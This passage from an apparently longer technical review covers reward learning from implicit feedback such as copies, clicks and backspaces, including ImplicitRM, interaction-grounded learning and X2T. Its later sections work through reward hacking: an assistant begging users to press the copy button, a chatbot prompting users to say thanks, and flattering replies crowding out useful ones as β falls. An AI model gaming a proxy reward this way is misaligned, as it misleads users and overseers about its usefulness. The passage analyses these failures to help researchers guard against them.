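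*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) investigates reports that corrected models get worse as the search engine that collected the clicks gets better. In its analysis, a good search engine does no harm if the click model describes users exactly. If the model is somewhat wrong and its errors correlate with where the engine places documents, the engine's choices amplify those errors. Weighting the training examples to even out these placements reduced the problem in simulations. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) proposes a two-stage correction, tested partly on clicks from Baidu. According to *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026), a research summary by the method's developer, this method ranks results better than earlier corrections. The summary also warns that choosing a model's settings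 by how well it predicts raw clicks can favour the worse ranker.

### Copying as liking and acting

Users clicked on nothing in more than half of the Baidu sessions that Hager and colleagues analysed. Missing feedback is even more common in chat, where it has little to do with position because the user normally gets a single reply and sees it. ImplicitRM therefore models the user's propensity to act instead of their attention. It uses the model introduced earlier, in which a user copies a reply only if they like it and are also inclined to act.

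Wang and colleagues treat a reply that nobody copied as unlabelled, since users might have liked or disliked it, and the training has to allow for both. Existing methods for learning from positive and unlabelled examples usually assume that every unlabelled example is equally likely to be a hidden positive. This is implausible in chat, where people copy facts much more readily than conversation.

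ImplicitRM uses a language model to convert the request and the reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two small networks take the embedding as input. One outputs ℓ, the estimated probability that the user likes the reply, and the other outputs t, the estimated probability that she acts. A copied reply certainly belongs to the group "likes and acts". For any other reply, the method calculates the probability of each of the three remaining groups. The last two columns of the table show the formulas' results for two pairs of values.

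| Group | Copied? | Probability if not copied | ℓ = 0.4, t = 0.5 | ℓ = 0.8, t = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and acts | Yes | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Likes, does not act | No | ℓ(1 − t)/(1 − ℓt) | 25% | 75% |
| Dislikes, disposed to act | No | (1 − ℓ)t/(1 − ℓt) | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| Dislikes, not disposed to act | No | (1 − ℓ)(1 − t)/(1 − ℓt) | 37.5% | 18.75% |

The training objective uses these probabilities as partial labels. For each reply, the network for liking minimises

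−w log ℓ − (1 − w) log(1 − ℓ),

where w is the probability that the user liked the reply. For a copied reply, w is 1. For an uncopied one, it is ℓ(1 − t)/(1 − ℓt), so with ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5 the reply counts as one-quarter liked and three-quarters disliked. A simple classifier would count it as entirely disliked. The network for acting has a matching objective, with the probability that the user was disposed to act in place of w. Training alternates between calculating the partial labels from the current networks and adjusting the networks to fit them. The aim is to find the values of ℓ and t that make the recorded copies and silences most probable. Once training is over, the network for liking serves as the reward model.

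RegressionEM, one of the corrections in the Baidu study, uses the same algebra as ImplicitRM, with relevance in place of liking and attention in place of acting. But it estimates attention from rank alone, while both networks in ImplicitRM receive the same embedding.

### Results with simulated silence

Wang and colleagues had no log of real copy events with known preferences, so they simulated one from three public datasets of explicit ratings. HelpSteer has about 37,000 pairs of requests and replies, scored for helpfulness. UltraFeedback has about 64,000 requests, with replies rated by GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues, with replies labeled for harmfulness. They split each rating scale at its median to label replies as liked or disliked. They then hid some of the liked labels at random, as if those users had stayed silent, and kept the true labels for testing.

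The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model accounts for. The middle row shows the result of the best earlier method on each dataset.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counted as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Best earlier method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer counting silence as dislike, a change the earlier methods for unlabelled data also make. ImplicitRM's lead over the best of them is modest, and on mean absolute error, another measure of accuracy, one earlier method does better on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simple classifier shrinks as users signal more of what they like. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when a tenth of the liked replies carried a visible signal and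 0.10 when nine-tenths did.

R² may also overstate the practical benefit. If users copy half of everything they like, a classifier that counts silence as dislike will learn scores that are half as large as they should be but in the right order. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β in the KL penalty, so the designer could undo it by halving β.

The downstream experiment avoids this objection by training policies with the learned rewards. The researchers trained two small language models for 20 steps using reward models learned from PKU-SafeRLHF, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether their replies to harmful requests were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the HarmBench safety score was 0.838 with the simple classifier, 0.906 with the best earlier method and 0.926 with ImplicitRM. The WildGuardMix scores were 0.765, 0.841 and 0.883. The methods ranked in the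 same order for Qwen3-4B. The gains are consistent, but a firm refusal counted as safe, and the experiment did not check whether the models remained helpful. Harmfulness is also very different from what a copy button records, since someone who asks for dangerous instructions may well copy them.

A bigger limitation is that Wang and colleagues simulated silence by hiding liked labels at random, which made the simulated users just as likely to copy a pleasant chat as a useful fact. The simulation leaves out the uneven action propensity that ImplicitRM was designed to handle. Performance fell when they froze the network that estimates this propensity, which they take as evidence that propensities vary between replies. But in this simulation, a frozen network could do badly simply because its constant value was wrong.

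### One copy rate, many explanations

Suppose users copy 20% of the replies of a certain kind. They might like 40% of these replies and copy half of the ones they like, or they might like 80% and copy a quarter of those. Both cases would produce the same copy rate in the log, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

ImplicitRM's training can't distinguish between values of ℓ and t whose product is 0.2. If the networks output ℓ = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the average partial label for liking is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so ℓ doesn't change. If they output ℓ = 0.8 and t = 0.25, the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, and ℓ again doesn't change. The log alone shows only that users like between 20% and 100% of these replies.

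Wang and colleagues prove that their objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss calculated from users' true preferences. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are already correct, but that information is missing from the log. An engineer who knew that 25% of the uncopied replies had pleased their readers could calculate the share of all replies that did so without any training, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4.

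The objective also does not determine which network represents liking. Both networks have the same design and input, and swapping their outputs only swaps their losses. The supposed reward model could therefore end up estimating how readily people copy a certain kind of text, and an assistant trained on it would learn to favor tables and code over conversation. If the two networks started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and each would output √0.2, or about 0.45.

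Such an even split could look like progress in a simulation. If users copy half of the replies they like, a simple classifier predicts 0.5 for a liked reply, while two identical networks would each predict √0.5, or about 0.71. This is closer to the true label of 1, even though the networks have not separated liking from acting. Higher accuracy in the experiments therefore does not prove that ImplicitRM has separated the two.

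Search researchers call this the identifiability problem. A model is identifiable if only one set of values fits the data, apart from harmless changes such as doubling all the relevance scores and halving all the attention scores. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis warn that standard click models give a single estimate even when many others would fit equally well. Their method instead outputs a range of plausible values, which they acknowledge is a useful approximation and not an exact measure of uncertainty.

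### How variation in rank breaks the tie

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out when a click log has a unique solution. They use a graph with a dot for each rank and a line between two dots if the same document has appeared at both ranks. Relevance is identifiable, up to a common scale, exactly when a path connects every dot to every other. In the earlier example, document A connects ranks 1 and 3, so its clicks reveal the ratio of attention between them. If rank 2 shares no document with any other rank, its clicks could reflect good documents that few people see or poor ones that everybody sees.

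The paper illustrates the danger with a simulation in which the ranks fall into two unconnected groups. Three standard corrections predicted the clicks almost perfectly, but their relevance estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.58 to 0.83. Moving a single document from one group to the other and collecting clicks on it there raised the correlation to at least 0.98. Collecting more clicks without moving a document did not help.

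Identifiability is harder to achieve when the probability that a user looks at a result depends on more than its rank. Chen and colleagues examined TianGong-ST, a real search log, and treated every combination of position and result type as a separate node in a graph. The 20,704 nodes formed 2,900 unconnected groups. In the most extreme case, no two items share the same circumstances. A model can then fit the log perfectly by treating all items as equally relevant and attributing every difference in clicks to those circumstances.

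Chat comes close to this extreme case if the probability that a user takes an action, such as copying, depends on the reply. A company can show the same search result at rank 1 and at rank 3, but it can't present a friendly conversation as a factual answer. The same features, such as subject, length and format, affect both whether people like a reply and whether they copy it.

A second solution from search doesn't carry over either. In their later paper, Hager and colleagues show that similar documents at different ranks can be treated as the same document if relevance changes smoothly with the documents' features. This works because rank is a separate input that can change while the features stay nearly the same. ImplicitRM has no such input, so any smooth increase in ℓ across similar replies can be offset by a smooth decrease in t, leaving the predicted copies unchanged, as long as both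 stay between 0 and 1.

### What could separate liking from acting

A chat company could experiment with the prominence of its copy button. Suppose users copy reply A 20% of the time when the button is prominent and 10% when it is small, while for reply B the figures are 8% and 4%. The experiment shows that the small button halves copying, but not whether people like B less than A or merely have less use for a copy of it. In the diagram, changing the button connects only presentations of the same reply.

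The company could instead assume that action propensity depends only on the request. If users copied one answer to a question 20% of the time and another 10% of the time, the company would then conclude that they like the first twice as often. This ratio is enough for many training methods, including the one in the downstream experiment above, which samples four replies to each request and compares their rewards. The assumption is reasonable when the replies look alike, but it fails when one puts its answer in a box and the other explains it in prose. A policy trained on such comparisons could raise its reward by making answers easier to copy.

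A more direct solution is to ask some of the silent users whether they were satisfied. If 25% of a random sample of those who did not copy were satisfied, the company can conclude that users like 40% of the replies and act on half of those. The pop-up questionnaire in the AI overviews study mentioned earlier collected this kind of evidence for search. But the people who answer must resemble those who don't. If mainly delighted and annoyed users respond, the survey also has an unknown action propensity.

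ImplicitRM makes two other assumptions that even a good survey would not remove. It assumes that liking and acting are independent for any given reply, although a delighted reader is probably more likely to share a reply than a contented one. It also treats every copy as a sign of approval, an assumption that methods that learn a signal's meaning from the data try to avoid. Wang and colleagues mention accidental clicks as a problem for future work. People who copy uncritically, like the overreliant users in the trip-planning study, are harder to deal with because they may sincerely like a reply that serves them badly.

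## Learning what a signal means from the data

A learner can try to infer what each signal means instead of assuming that a copy or a click means approval. Suppose the owner of a smart speaker mutters "right" when an answer pleases her and "fine" when it annoys her, and nobody tells the device which is which. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) asked when a learner could infer these meanings from the interaction alone.

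In each round of interaction-grounded learning (IGL), the learner observes a situation x, chooses an output a from a fixed list and receives feedback y, which could be anything from a click to a recording of brain activity. The reward r, which the learner never observes, is 1 if the output satisfied the user and 0 if it didn't.

Without further assumptions the problem has no solution, because many different ways of dividing reactions into good and bad would fit the same log. Xie and colleagues therefore assume conditional independence:

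P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | r).

Once we know whether the owner was satisfied, also knowing her question and the speaker's answer doesn't help us predict her reaction. For example, she is as likely to say "right" after a good weather report as after a good recipe.

### Training a decoder and a policy together

The learner trains a policy π and a reward decoder ψ, which converts each reaction into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. It can't simply maximise the average decoded reward, since a decoder that outputs 1 for every reaction would get a perfect score. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the difference between the policy's decoded reward and that of a policy known to be bad, such as choosing outputs at random. If V is a policy's true average reward, conditional independence makes this difference equal to

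(V(π) − V(bad policy)) × D,

where D is the decoder's average output for satisfied users minus its average output for dissatisfied ones. A constant decoder has D = 0 and gains nothing. A good policy and an accurate decoder make both factors large.

However, the product is also positive when both factors are negative. If the decoder treats every good reaction as bad and every bad one as good, the worst policy scores well. The table assumes that exactly one of the available outputs is right for each request.

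| Outputs to choose from | Best policy, correct decoder | Worst policy, reversed decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | (−0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.67 × 1 = 0.67 | (−0.33) × (−1) = 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | (−0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |

With two outputs the scores tie, and the speaker could learn to seek answers that annoy its owner. To break the tie, the designer has to supply one fact from outside the log, which is that random outputs fail more often than they succeed. This is plainly true of guessing one digit out of ten, but much less clear for a language model, because replies sampled from a decent chatbot may satisfy most of its users. Few companies would serve bad replies on purpose to get a baseline.

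Xie and colleagues tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The learner guessed which digit a picture showed, then received a picture of a 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong, with no hint of what these pictures meant. After 60,000 examples it classified 82.2% of digits correctly, compared with 85.6% for a learner that saw the true reward for each guess.

Clustering the feedback would have been enough for that task, but not in general. The paper describes ten versions of the task. In version 7, for example, a right guess produces a picture of a 7 and a wrong guess produces a picture of any other digit. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so all ten versions produce the same even mixture of digits. IGL can distinguish the versions where clustering can't, because it searches for the kind of feedback that becomes more common under some better policy.

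Conditional independence describes most assistants poorly, since people copy code more readily than jokes even if they like both. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, let the feedback depend on the output as well as on the reward, and learned a separate decoder for each output. In one simulation, a person imagines one of three numbers, a computer displays its guess, and a brain scan records a mixture of the person's responses to seeing the guess and to judging it. The original method, which assumes conditional independence, was right about 33% of the time, no better than chance, while the new one reached 89% with little noise and 64% with more. Across 271 classification datasets, the original method averaged 15.7%, compared with 25.3% from always giving the same answer, so learning from feedback under a wrong assumption can be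 worse than ignoring it.

### Users who signal in different ways

The 2022 method described above still requires all users to express themselves in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. Its method, IGL-P, lets the meaning of feedback vary between users, but requires each user to react in the same way to all the content she likes.

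IGL-P relies on a step called inverse kinematics, a robotics term for working out a movement from its result. Given a user and her reaction, a classifier predicts which item the system showed her. Suppose a news feed picks one of ten articles at random to show a reader. She likes two of the ten, doesn't care about seven and hates one. She clicks on articles she likes, presses "dislike" on the one she hates and otherwise does nothing.

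| Reaction | Articles that could have caused it | Probability of each | Compared with 10% beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 2 | 50% | 5 times |
| Nothing | 7 | 14.3% | 1.4 times |
| Dislike | 1 | 100% | 10 times |

If the reader is indifferent more than half of the time, an indifferent reaction can never more than double the probability that a particular article was the one shown. IGL-P therefore classifies any reaction that more than doubles this probability as a sign that the reader cared. The result depends on how much her clicking varies with the article, not on how often she clicks. Another reader might never click but save what she likes, and "save" would then replace "click" in the table without an engineer assigning it a value.

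The table also shows why two reward states are too few. A dislike is more informative than a click, so a learner that distinguishes only satisfaction from its absence would count a dislike as a success. Maghakian and colleagues noticed this in product data, where a two-state learner sometimes maximised plainly negative feedback. In a simulation from their workshop paper, such a learner alternated between pleasing and displeasing users.

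IGL-P therefore distinguishes satisfaction (1), indifference (0) and dissatisfaction (−1). To tell satisfaction from dissatisfaction, the designer must fix the meaning of one signal in advance by naming one that satisfied users never give, such as a dislike. If dissatisfied users press "dislike" with probability α, each dislike scores −1/α, and every other strong reaction scores 1. With α = 0.2, an article that annoys a reader scores 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 on average. The sign is right, but the penalty for annoying a reader is only a fifth of the reward for pleasing her.

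In the workshop simulation, dissatisfied users skipped 80% of the time and clicked dislike the other 20%, and the three-state learner still avoided displeasing them. But each simulated signal belonged to exactly one reward state, whereas real people sometimes press the wrong button.

### Reader groups and a real product

Maghakian and colleagues tested fairness between groups of users in a simulation based on 2016 Facebook posts from five American news outlets. They compared IGL-P with two rewards modelled on rewards Facebook had used. One favoured emoji reactions, which Facebook had at one point weighted five times as heavily as a like, and the other favoured comments. The comment reward helped readers of CBS News but increased dissatisfaction among readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times*. IGL-P did about equally well for all five outlets' readers.

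These readers were simulated, and the researchers inferred what each group enjoyed partly from reactions to the posts. IGL-P also used the "angry" reaction as its definitely negative signal, although a reader may be angry about a corrupt official but glad to have read the article.

The product test used millions of interactions with Windows Spotlight, which recommends images to Windows users. The table gives the number of clicks, likes and dislikes relative to those under a hand-made reward that Microsoft already used, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

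| Learner | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGL-P, two states | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
| IGL-P, three states | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |

The two-state version increased dislikes by a third. All three of the three-state version's intervals include 1, and the paper's caption describes it as equivalent to the hand-made reward, although the paper's discussion and Microsoft Research's announcement say it performed better. Even equivalent performance is useful, because nobody had to tune weights for the three-state version. In data from another period, the three-state version had 8% fewer dislikes than the baseline, while a policy trained on clicks alone had 31% more.

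In all these evaluations, each user gave feedback only once, so IGL-P could learn how people with similar recorded features tend to react, but not the habits of any one person.

### Text reactions and longer conversations

In *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) adapted IGL-P to written replies. For each of 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, a large model wrote one good answer and a very small model wrote four bad ones. The large model then played the user and wrote a satisfied or dissatisfied reaction to each answer. The researchers trained a version of Llama-3-8B on the first 10,000 questions to predict which answer had prompted a given reaction, then used its predictions as rewards on the rest.

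With five answers, each starts at 20%, so the doubling rule has a threshold of 40%. A prediction of 39% would get no reward and one of 41% would get full reward, so a small error could change the result. Zhang and colleagues replaced this jump with a reward that increases gradually as the prediction rises from 30% to 40%. They proved that with enough interactions, the policy's average reward approaches the best possible. In the experiment, the policy learned to prefer the good answers without any labels.

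This method could fail on real complaints. A user who writes "the capital isn't Lyon" reveals almost exactly which answer the assistant gave, so that answer's probability far more than doubles, and the two-state rule counts the complaint as a success. The theory excludes such cases by assuming that a reaction reveals the answer only through the user's satisfaction. The policy still learned from simulated users, so they evidently didn't break this assumption too badly, but the researchers had told them whether to be satisfied.

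*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to conversations in which an assistant takes several steps before it gets any feedback. The multi-step method learns more slowly than the single-step one. Halving the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall from the best policy takes about 8 times as many interactions with the single-step method and about 16 times as many with the multi-step method. The designer must also assign a value to dead ends such as "I don't know", because every next step there draws the same reaction and the reward can't be inferred from the log. In a test on restaurant and film bookings, the average reward rose to 0.95 out of 1, but the conversations had only two turns, a clarifying question and then a booking, and a language model generated the wrong options.

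Two other extensions change what the learner extracts from feedback. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) trains the decoder so that, given its output, the feedback carries as little information as possible about the situation and the chosen action. This enforces the original independence assumption on the decoder, but users' actual feedback may still violate it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses the content of the feedback. "Wrong city, I meant Boston" rules out far more possibilities than a reward of 0 does, and the paper shows cases in which learning from such language is exponentially faster than learning from rewards.

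### A choice as evidence about a goal

IGL needs a learner that varies its outputs and watches how the reactions change. Another approach starts from a theory of how people choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat behaviour as a choice from a set of options C by someone who tends to prefer better ones. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

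where r is the user's own reward and the sum runs over all the options c′ in C. Here β measures how reliably people choose well and has nothing to do with the strength of a KL penalty. If β is 0, they choose at random, and as β grows, they almost always pick the best option.

Suppose a coding assistant finds an error and offers two buttons, "Fix" and "Explain", and the programmer clicks "Explain". Before the click, the assistant assigned an 80% probability to her just wanting working code and 20% to her wanting to understand the error. The option that matches her goal is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. With β = 1, she picks the matching option with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%.

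| Goal | Before | Chance of clicking "Explain" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code | 80% | 27% | 0.215 | 60% |
| Understanding | 20% | 73% | 0.146 | 40% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.361. One click doubles the probability that she wants to understand errors, but the other goal is still more likely. A second click on "Explain" at the next error would raise the probability that she wants to understand errors to 65%. With β = 3, a single click would have raised it to 83%.

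The assistant's inference depends on the set of options as well as the click. If the assistant had offered only "Explain" and she had to press it to continue, she would have clicked it under either goal, so the assistant would have learned nothing. When the set consists of two search results, the formula reduces to the logistic comparison described earlier for clicked and skipped results.

Some of the options people choose between are easy to overlook. Jeon and colleagues treat switching off a robot as a choice between what the robot has done so far and what it was about to do. Pressing "stop" in a chat window is the same kind of choice. Jeon and colleagues also cite evidence that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. On that reading, a thumbs-down means the reply was worse than the user expected, and the same reply from a weaker assistant might have received a thumbs-up.

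### Inferring goals from whole sessions

Inverse reinforcement learning applies this idea to a sequence of actions. It infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour under a given reward. *Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2017) treats the user as the agent and the product as the environment she moves through.

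They tried this on logs from the information points of an archaeological museum, where visitors could look at three objects on each of eight topics. Of about 21,000 sessions, 4,694 had the necessary information, 1,135 from children and 3,559 from adults. The reward was a weighted sum of each situation's features, such as its topic and how long the visitor stayed. The algorithm searched for weights under which simulated visitors would encounter the same mix of features as the real ones.

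Food had the largest weight for both groups, 1.50 for children and 1.36 for adults. Death had a weight of 0.65 for children and 0.13 for adults, which the researchers suggest is because children are more curious about frightening things. Architecture had a weight of 0.27 for children and −0.71 for adults. But the study doesn't report how uncertain these weights are, and the method attributes the effects of anything its model leaves out to preference. If a queue or a poor display kept adults away from the architecture exhibits, the algorithm would infer that they disliked architecture.

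### The click as reward and the click as evidence

In the earlier example of the programmer with two buttons, a reward of 1 for each click would give the assistant the same incentive as with clickbait, and it could gain by making a button brighter. A reply that contained both the corrected code and a short explanation would earn nothing, because the programmer would have no reason to click.

If the click is only evidence of what the user wants, the assistant scores each reply by its expected value to her. A reply with both parts is good under either goal, so it scores well even without a click. An assistant with an accurate model of her choices also gains nothing by making the button brighter to provoke a click, since it would account for the brightness and learn little from the result.

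This advantage depends on the model being accurate. Suppose the programmer always presses whichever button comes first, which happens to be "Explain", although she only wants working code. A model that included this habit would stay at 20%, because she would click the button under either goal. The model in the table instead climbs to 97% after five clicks. More data moves it further toward the wrong answer, and the designer's initial guess would have been more accurate. Jeon and colleagues warn that adaptation can infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

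Lowering β makes people's choices noisier in the model, but the model still assumes that they pick better options more often than worse ones. If a feed tempts its users into watching things they regret, as in the two-system model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, any positive β leads the assistant to conclude that they value those things. Jin and colleagues make the reward model depend on a persona inferred from each user's past conversations, but a long history of regretted choices would cause the same error there.

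The distinction also weakens once training begins. IGL treats feedback as evidence when it trains the decoder, but the policy then maximises the decoder's output as an ordinary reward. If the decoder has learned that "thanks" means satisfaction, a chatbot could raise its score by asking users to say thanks. The conditional independence assumption rules this out in theory, because under it a reply can change the feedback only by changing the user's satisfaction.

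## Starting from an existing model

An assistant that starts from a prior policy doesn't give its first users the random outputs that the simplest form of interaction-grounded learning would, but the prior policy also influences how the assistant ends up behaving.

X2T ("x-to-text") is a small example of this approach (Gao, Reddy and colleagues, 2022). It is a typing system for people who can't use a keyboard and instead type by looking at words on a screen, drawing letters or producing brain signals that an implant records. X2T assumes the user already has an interface that converts these signals into text. It keeps that interface and uses the user's backspaces to correct it.

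### Learning from backspaces

The reward is 0 if the user deletes the word that the interface has just typed, and 1 otherwise. Doing nothing therefore counts as approval, whereas a simple reward based on copying counts it as rejection. Treating it as approval is reasonable for typing, because the user sees every word and has to delete the wrong ones to finish the sentence. Gao and colleagues assume that the user can backspace without the interface's help, for example with a physical button, and that she usually deletes wrong words and rarely deletes right ones.

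A classifier learns to predict this reward from the user's signal x and the output a. It is first trained on logs from the old interface, so it can predict some of that interface's errors before X2T types its first word. It then keeps learning from each new word.

To combine the classifier with the old interface, imagine that the old interface receives the same signal many times, and consider only the occasions on which the user keeps the result (r = 1). By Bayes' theorem, the share of these occasions on which the output was a is

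P(a | x, r = 1) = P(r = 1 | x, a) · π₀(a | x) / P(r = 1 | x),

where π₀ is the old interface. The denominator is the same for every output, so

π(a | x) ∝ P(r = 1 | x, a) · π₀(a | x).

X2T uses this as its new policy, with the classifier's prediction as the first factor. The table works through a case with three words.

| Word | Old interface's probability | Predicted chance of no backspace | Product | New probability |
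|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Out of 1,000 attempts with the old interface, the user would keep 470 words, and 270 of those would be B. If the predictions are right, the new policy raises the chance that she keeps the typed word from 47% to 67%, and always choosing B would raise it to 90%. In the gaze and implant experiments, Gao and colleagues chose the word with the largest product instead of sampling, because sampling sometimes picked a worse word and added little useful exploration.

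### Gaze, handwriting and a brain implant

In the gaze study, 12 people selected words by looking at one of eight arranged in a circle, and the interface predicted their choice from webcam images. They typed assigned sentences, so the researchers knew the right word every time. Each person first made 250 selections with the old interface to produce the starting log, then another 250 with the old interface and 250 with X2T. In this second stage, half used X2T first.

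The two interfaces were about equally accurate at first. The old one then got worse, perhaps because people moved their heads or the light changed, while X2T's accuracy barely changed. Ten of the 12 participants did better with X2T, and the benefit was smallest for those whose old interface already worked well.

Participants deleted wrong words and kept right ones 98.6% of the time, so a backspace in this task is a much more reliable signal than a click or a copy. The researchers replayed the recorded data with some of the rewards reversed. X2T still beat the old interface over a wide range of error rates, and did worse only when half of the rewards were wrong and so carried no information.

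Another replay tested whether people had adapted to X2T. X2T was less accurate on signals people produced while using the old interface than on signals they produced while using X2T. Logs from an old product therefore come from people who have adapted to that product, which is a further reason to prefer on-policy data.

The handwriting study used existing samples from 60 people, which the researchers distorted. A program pressed backspace after every wrong guess. The old interface combined a letter classifier, trained on a different collection of handwriting, with a language model that predicted the next letter. X2T was significantly more accurate than the old interface. The researchers then removed X2T's components one at a time.

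| Component removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Training the classifier on old logs | Lower at first, little difference later |
| The old interface as prior policy | Lower throughout |
| Learning from new feedback | Little difference at first, a substantial loss later |

Each resulting interface worked mainly for the user whose letters it was trained on. For four users picked at random, it recognised between 46% and 99.5% of the user's own letters, but only a few per cent of anyone else's. The highest figures may partly reflect memorisation, because the study replayed 1,000 letters from a collection with only two samples of each lower-case letter per person.

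Finally, one person with a brain implant chose among four buttons. Over 300 selections, X2T was right 60.7% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the old interface. The old interface never chose the top button, whereas X2T chose it 70.2% of the time when it was the right one.

This comparison favours X2T because the old interface had learned from older recordings, and the researchers tested it on signals the participant had produced while using X2T. A program again supplied the backspaces, so the pilot shows that recent error signals help, but it does not show that the participant's own backspaces would have been good enough.

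The pilot also used the old interface differently, only to set the classifier's starting weights. X2T gave all four buttons equal prior probability, which reduces the formula to the classifier alone. Multiplying by the old interface's probabilities could have done harm. For example, if an interface gives the right button a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one 0.999, and the classifier predicts success rates of 90% and 10%, the right button still ends up with a probability below 1%.

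### Signals that people find natural

A designer may also choose a prior because people will understand it easily. Christie, Nemlekar and Losey (2024), in *Personalizing Interfaces to Humans with User-Friendly Priors*, studied signals that a machine sends to a person. An autonomous car, for example, might use a light on its roof to show whether it will drive aggressively or defensively. The learner searches for a signalling policy π that maximises

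I(a; θ | s) − KL(π ‖ P₀),

where I measures how much the person's actions a reveal about the hidden fact θ in situation s. If drivers behave differently around aggressive and defensive cars, the light is conveying something. The KL term penalises signals that depart from the prior P₀.

That prior was the rule that opposite facts should have opposite signals, which the researchers expected people to find natural. For example, if a bright light means an aggressive driver, a dark one means a defensive driver. In simulations, this rule worked better than the rule that similar facts should have similar signals. The two rules also conflicted, because the first spreads signals out and the second groups them together.

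Fifteen people then tried three interfaces: one with the first rule, one that learned without a prior, and one tuned to their scores on the task. With the prior, they ended up significantly closer to a hidden treasure. They also had fewer collisions in a driving game, though this result was only borderline significant. They rated the signals as more consistent in the treasure task, but no other difference in ratings was significant.

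The study suggests a reason to stay close to a familiar interface even when another would be equally informative, since people have to learn what a new one means. Although the study did not use clicks or backspaces as rewards, a product that learns from clicks may likewise reject a better layout because its users are not yet used to it.

### The same formula in language models

The best policy under the KL penalty described earlier has the same form as X2T's. For a single situation, training maximises

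Σ π(a) · R(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a)).

Let π* be the policy π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then R(a) = β · log(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Since Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, the best choice is π = π*.

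X2T's policy is the case where β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the predicted chance of no backspace, because exp(log p) = p. With β = 0.5, the formula squares each prediction, which gives the three words in the earlier example probabilities of 6%, 78% and 16%. As β approaches 0, the probability of choosing B approaches 100%.

Designers of chat assistants often use a predicted probability as the reward instead of its logarithm, which makes a difference for very bad outputs. X2T never types a word with a predicted success rate of zero. But with a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 1, training can change the odds between two outputs by a factor of at most e (about 2.7), so a useless reply would remain fairly common. A larger improvement requires a lower β, which also weakens the protection that the prior policy provides.

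Suppose that one in 1,000 of the prior policy's replies to a certain request includes a plea to press the copy button, and that the reward is 1 higher for these replies than for all others. After training, the odds of a reply with the plea are (0.001/0.999) · exp(1/β).

| β | Odds of the begging reply | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 96% |

The begging reply becomes more likely than all the others combined once β falls below about 0.145. Making it rarer in the prior policy helps little, because with β = 0.1, a reply a thousand times rarer needs only 0.69 more reward to reach the same odds.

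### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means continuing to raise a proxy reward after the true value has begun to fall. This can happen even when every policy is the best one for its value of β, as in the following example. An assistant's prior policy gives useless replies 70% of the time, useful ones 29% and flattering ones 1%. Useless replies score 0 on both proxy reward and true value, and useful replies score 1 on both. Flattering replies have a proxy reward of 1.5, because users thank the assistant for them, but a true value of −1.

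| β | Share of flattering replies | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 1.13 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 84% | 1.42 | −0.67 |

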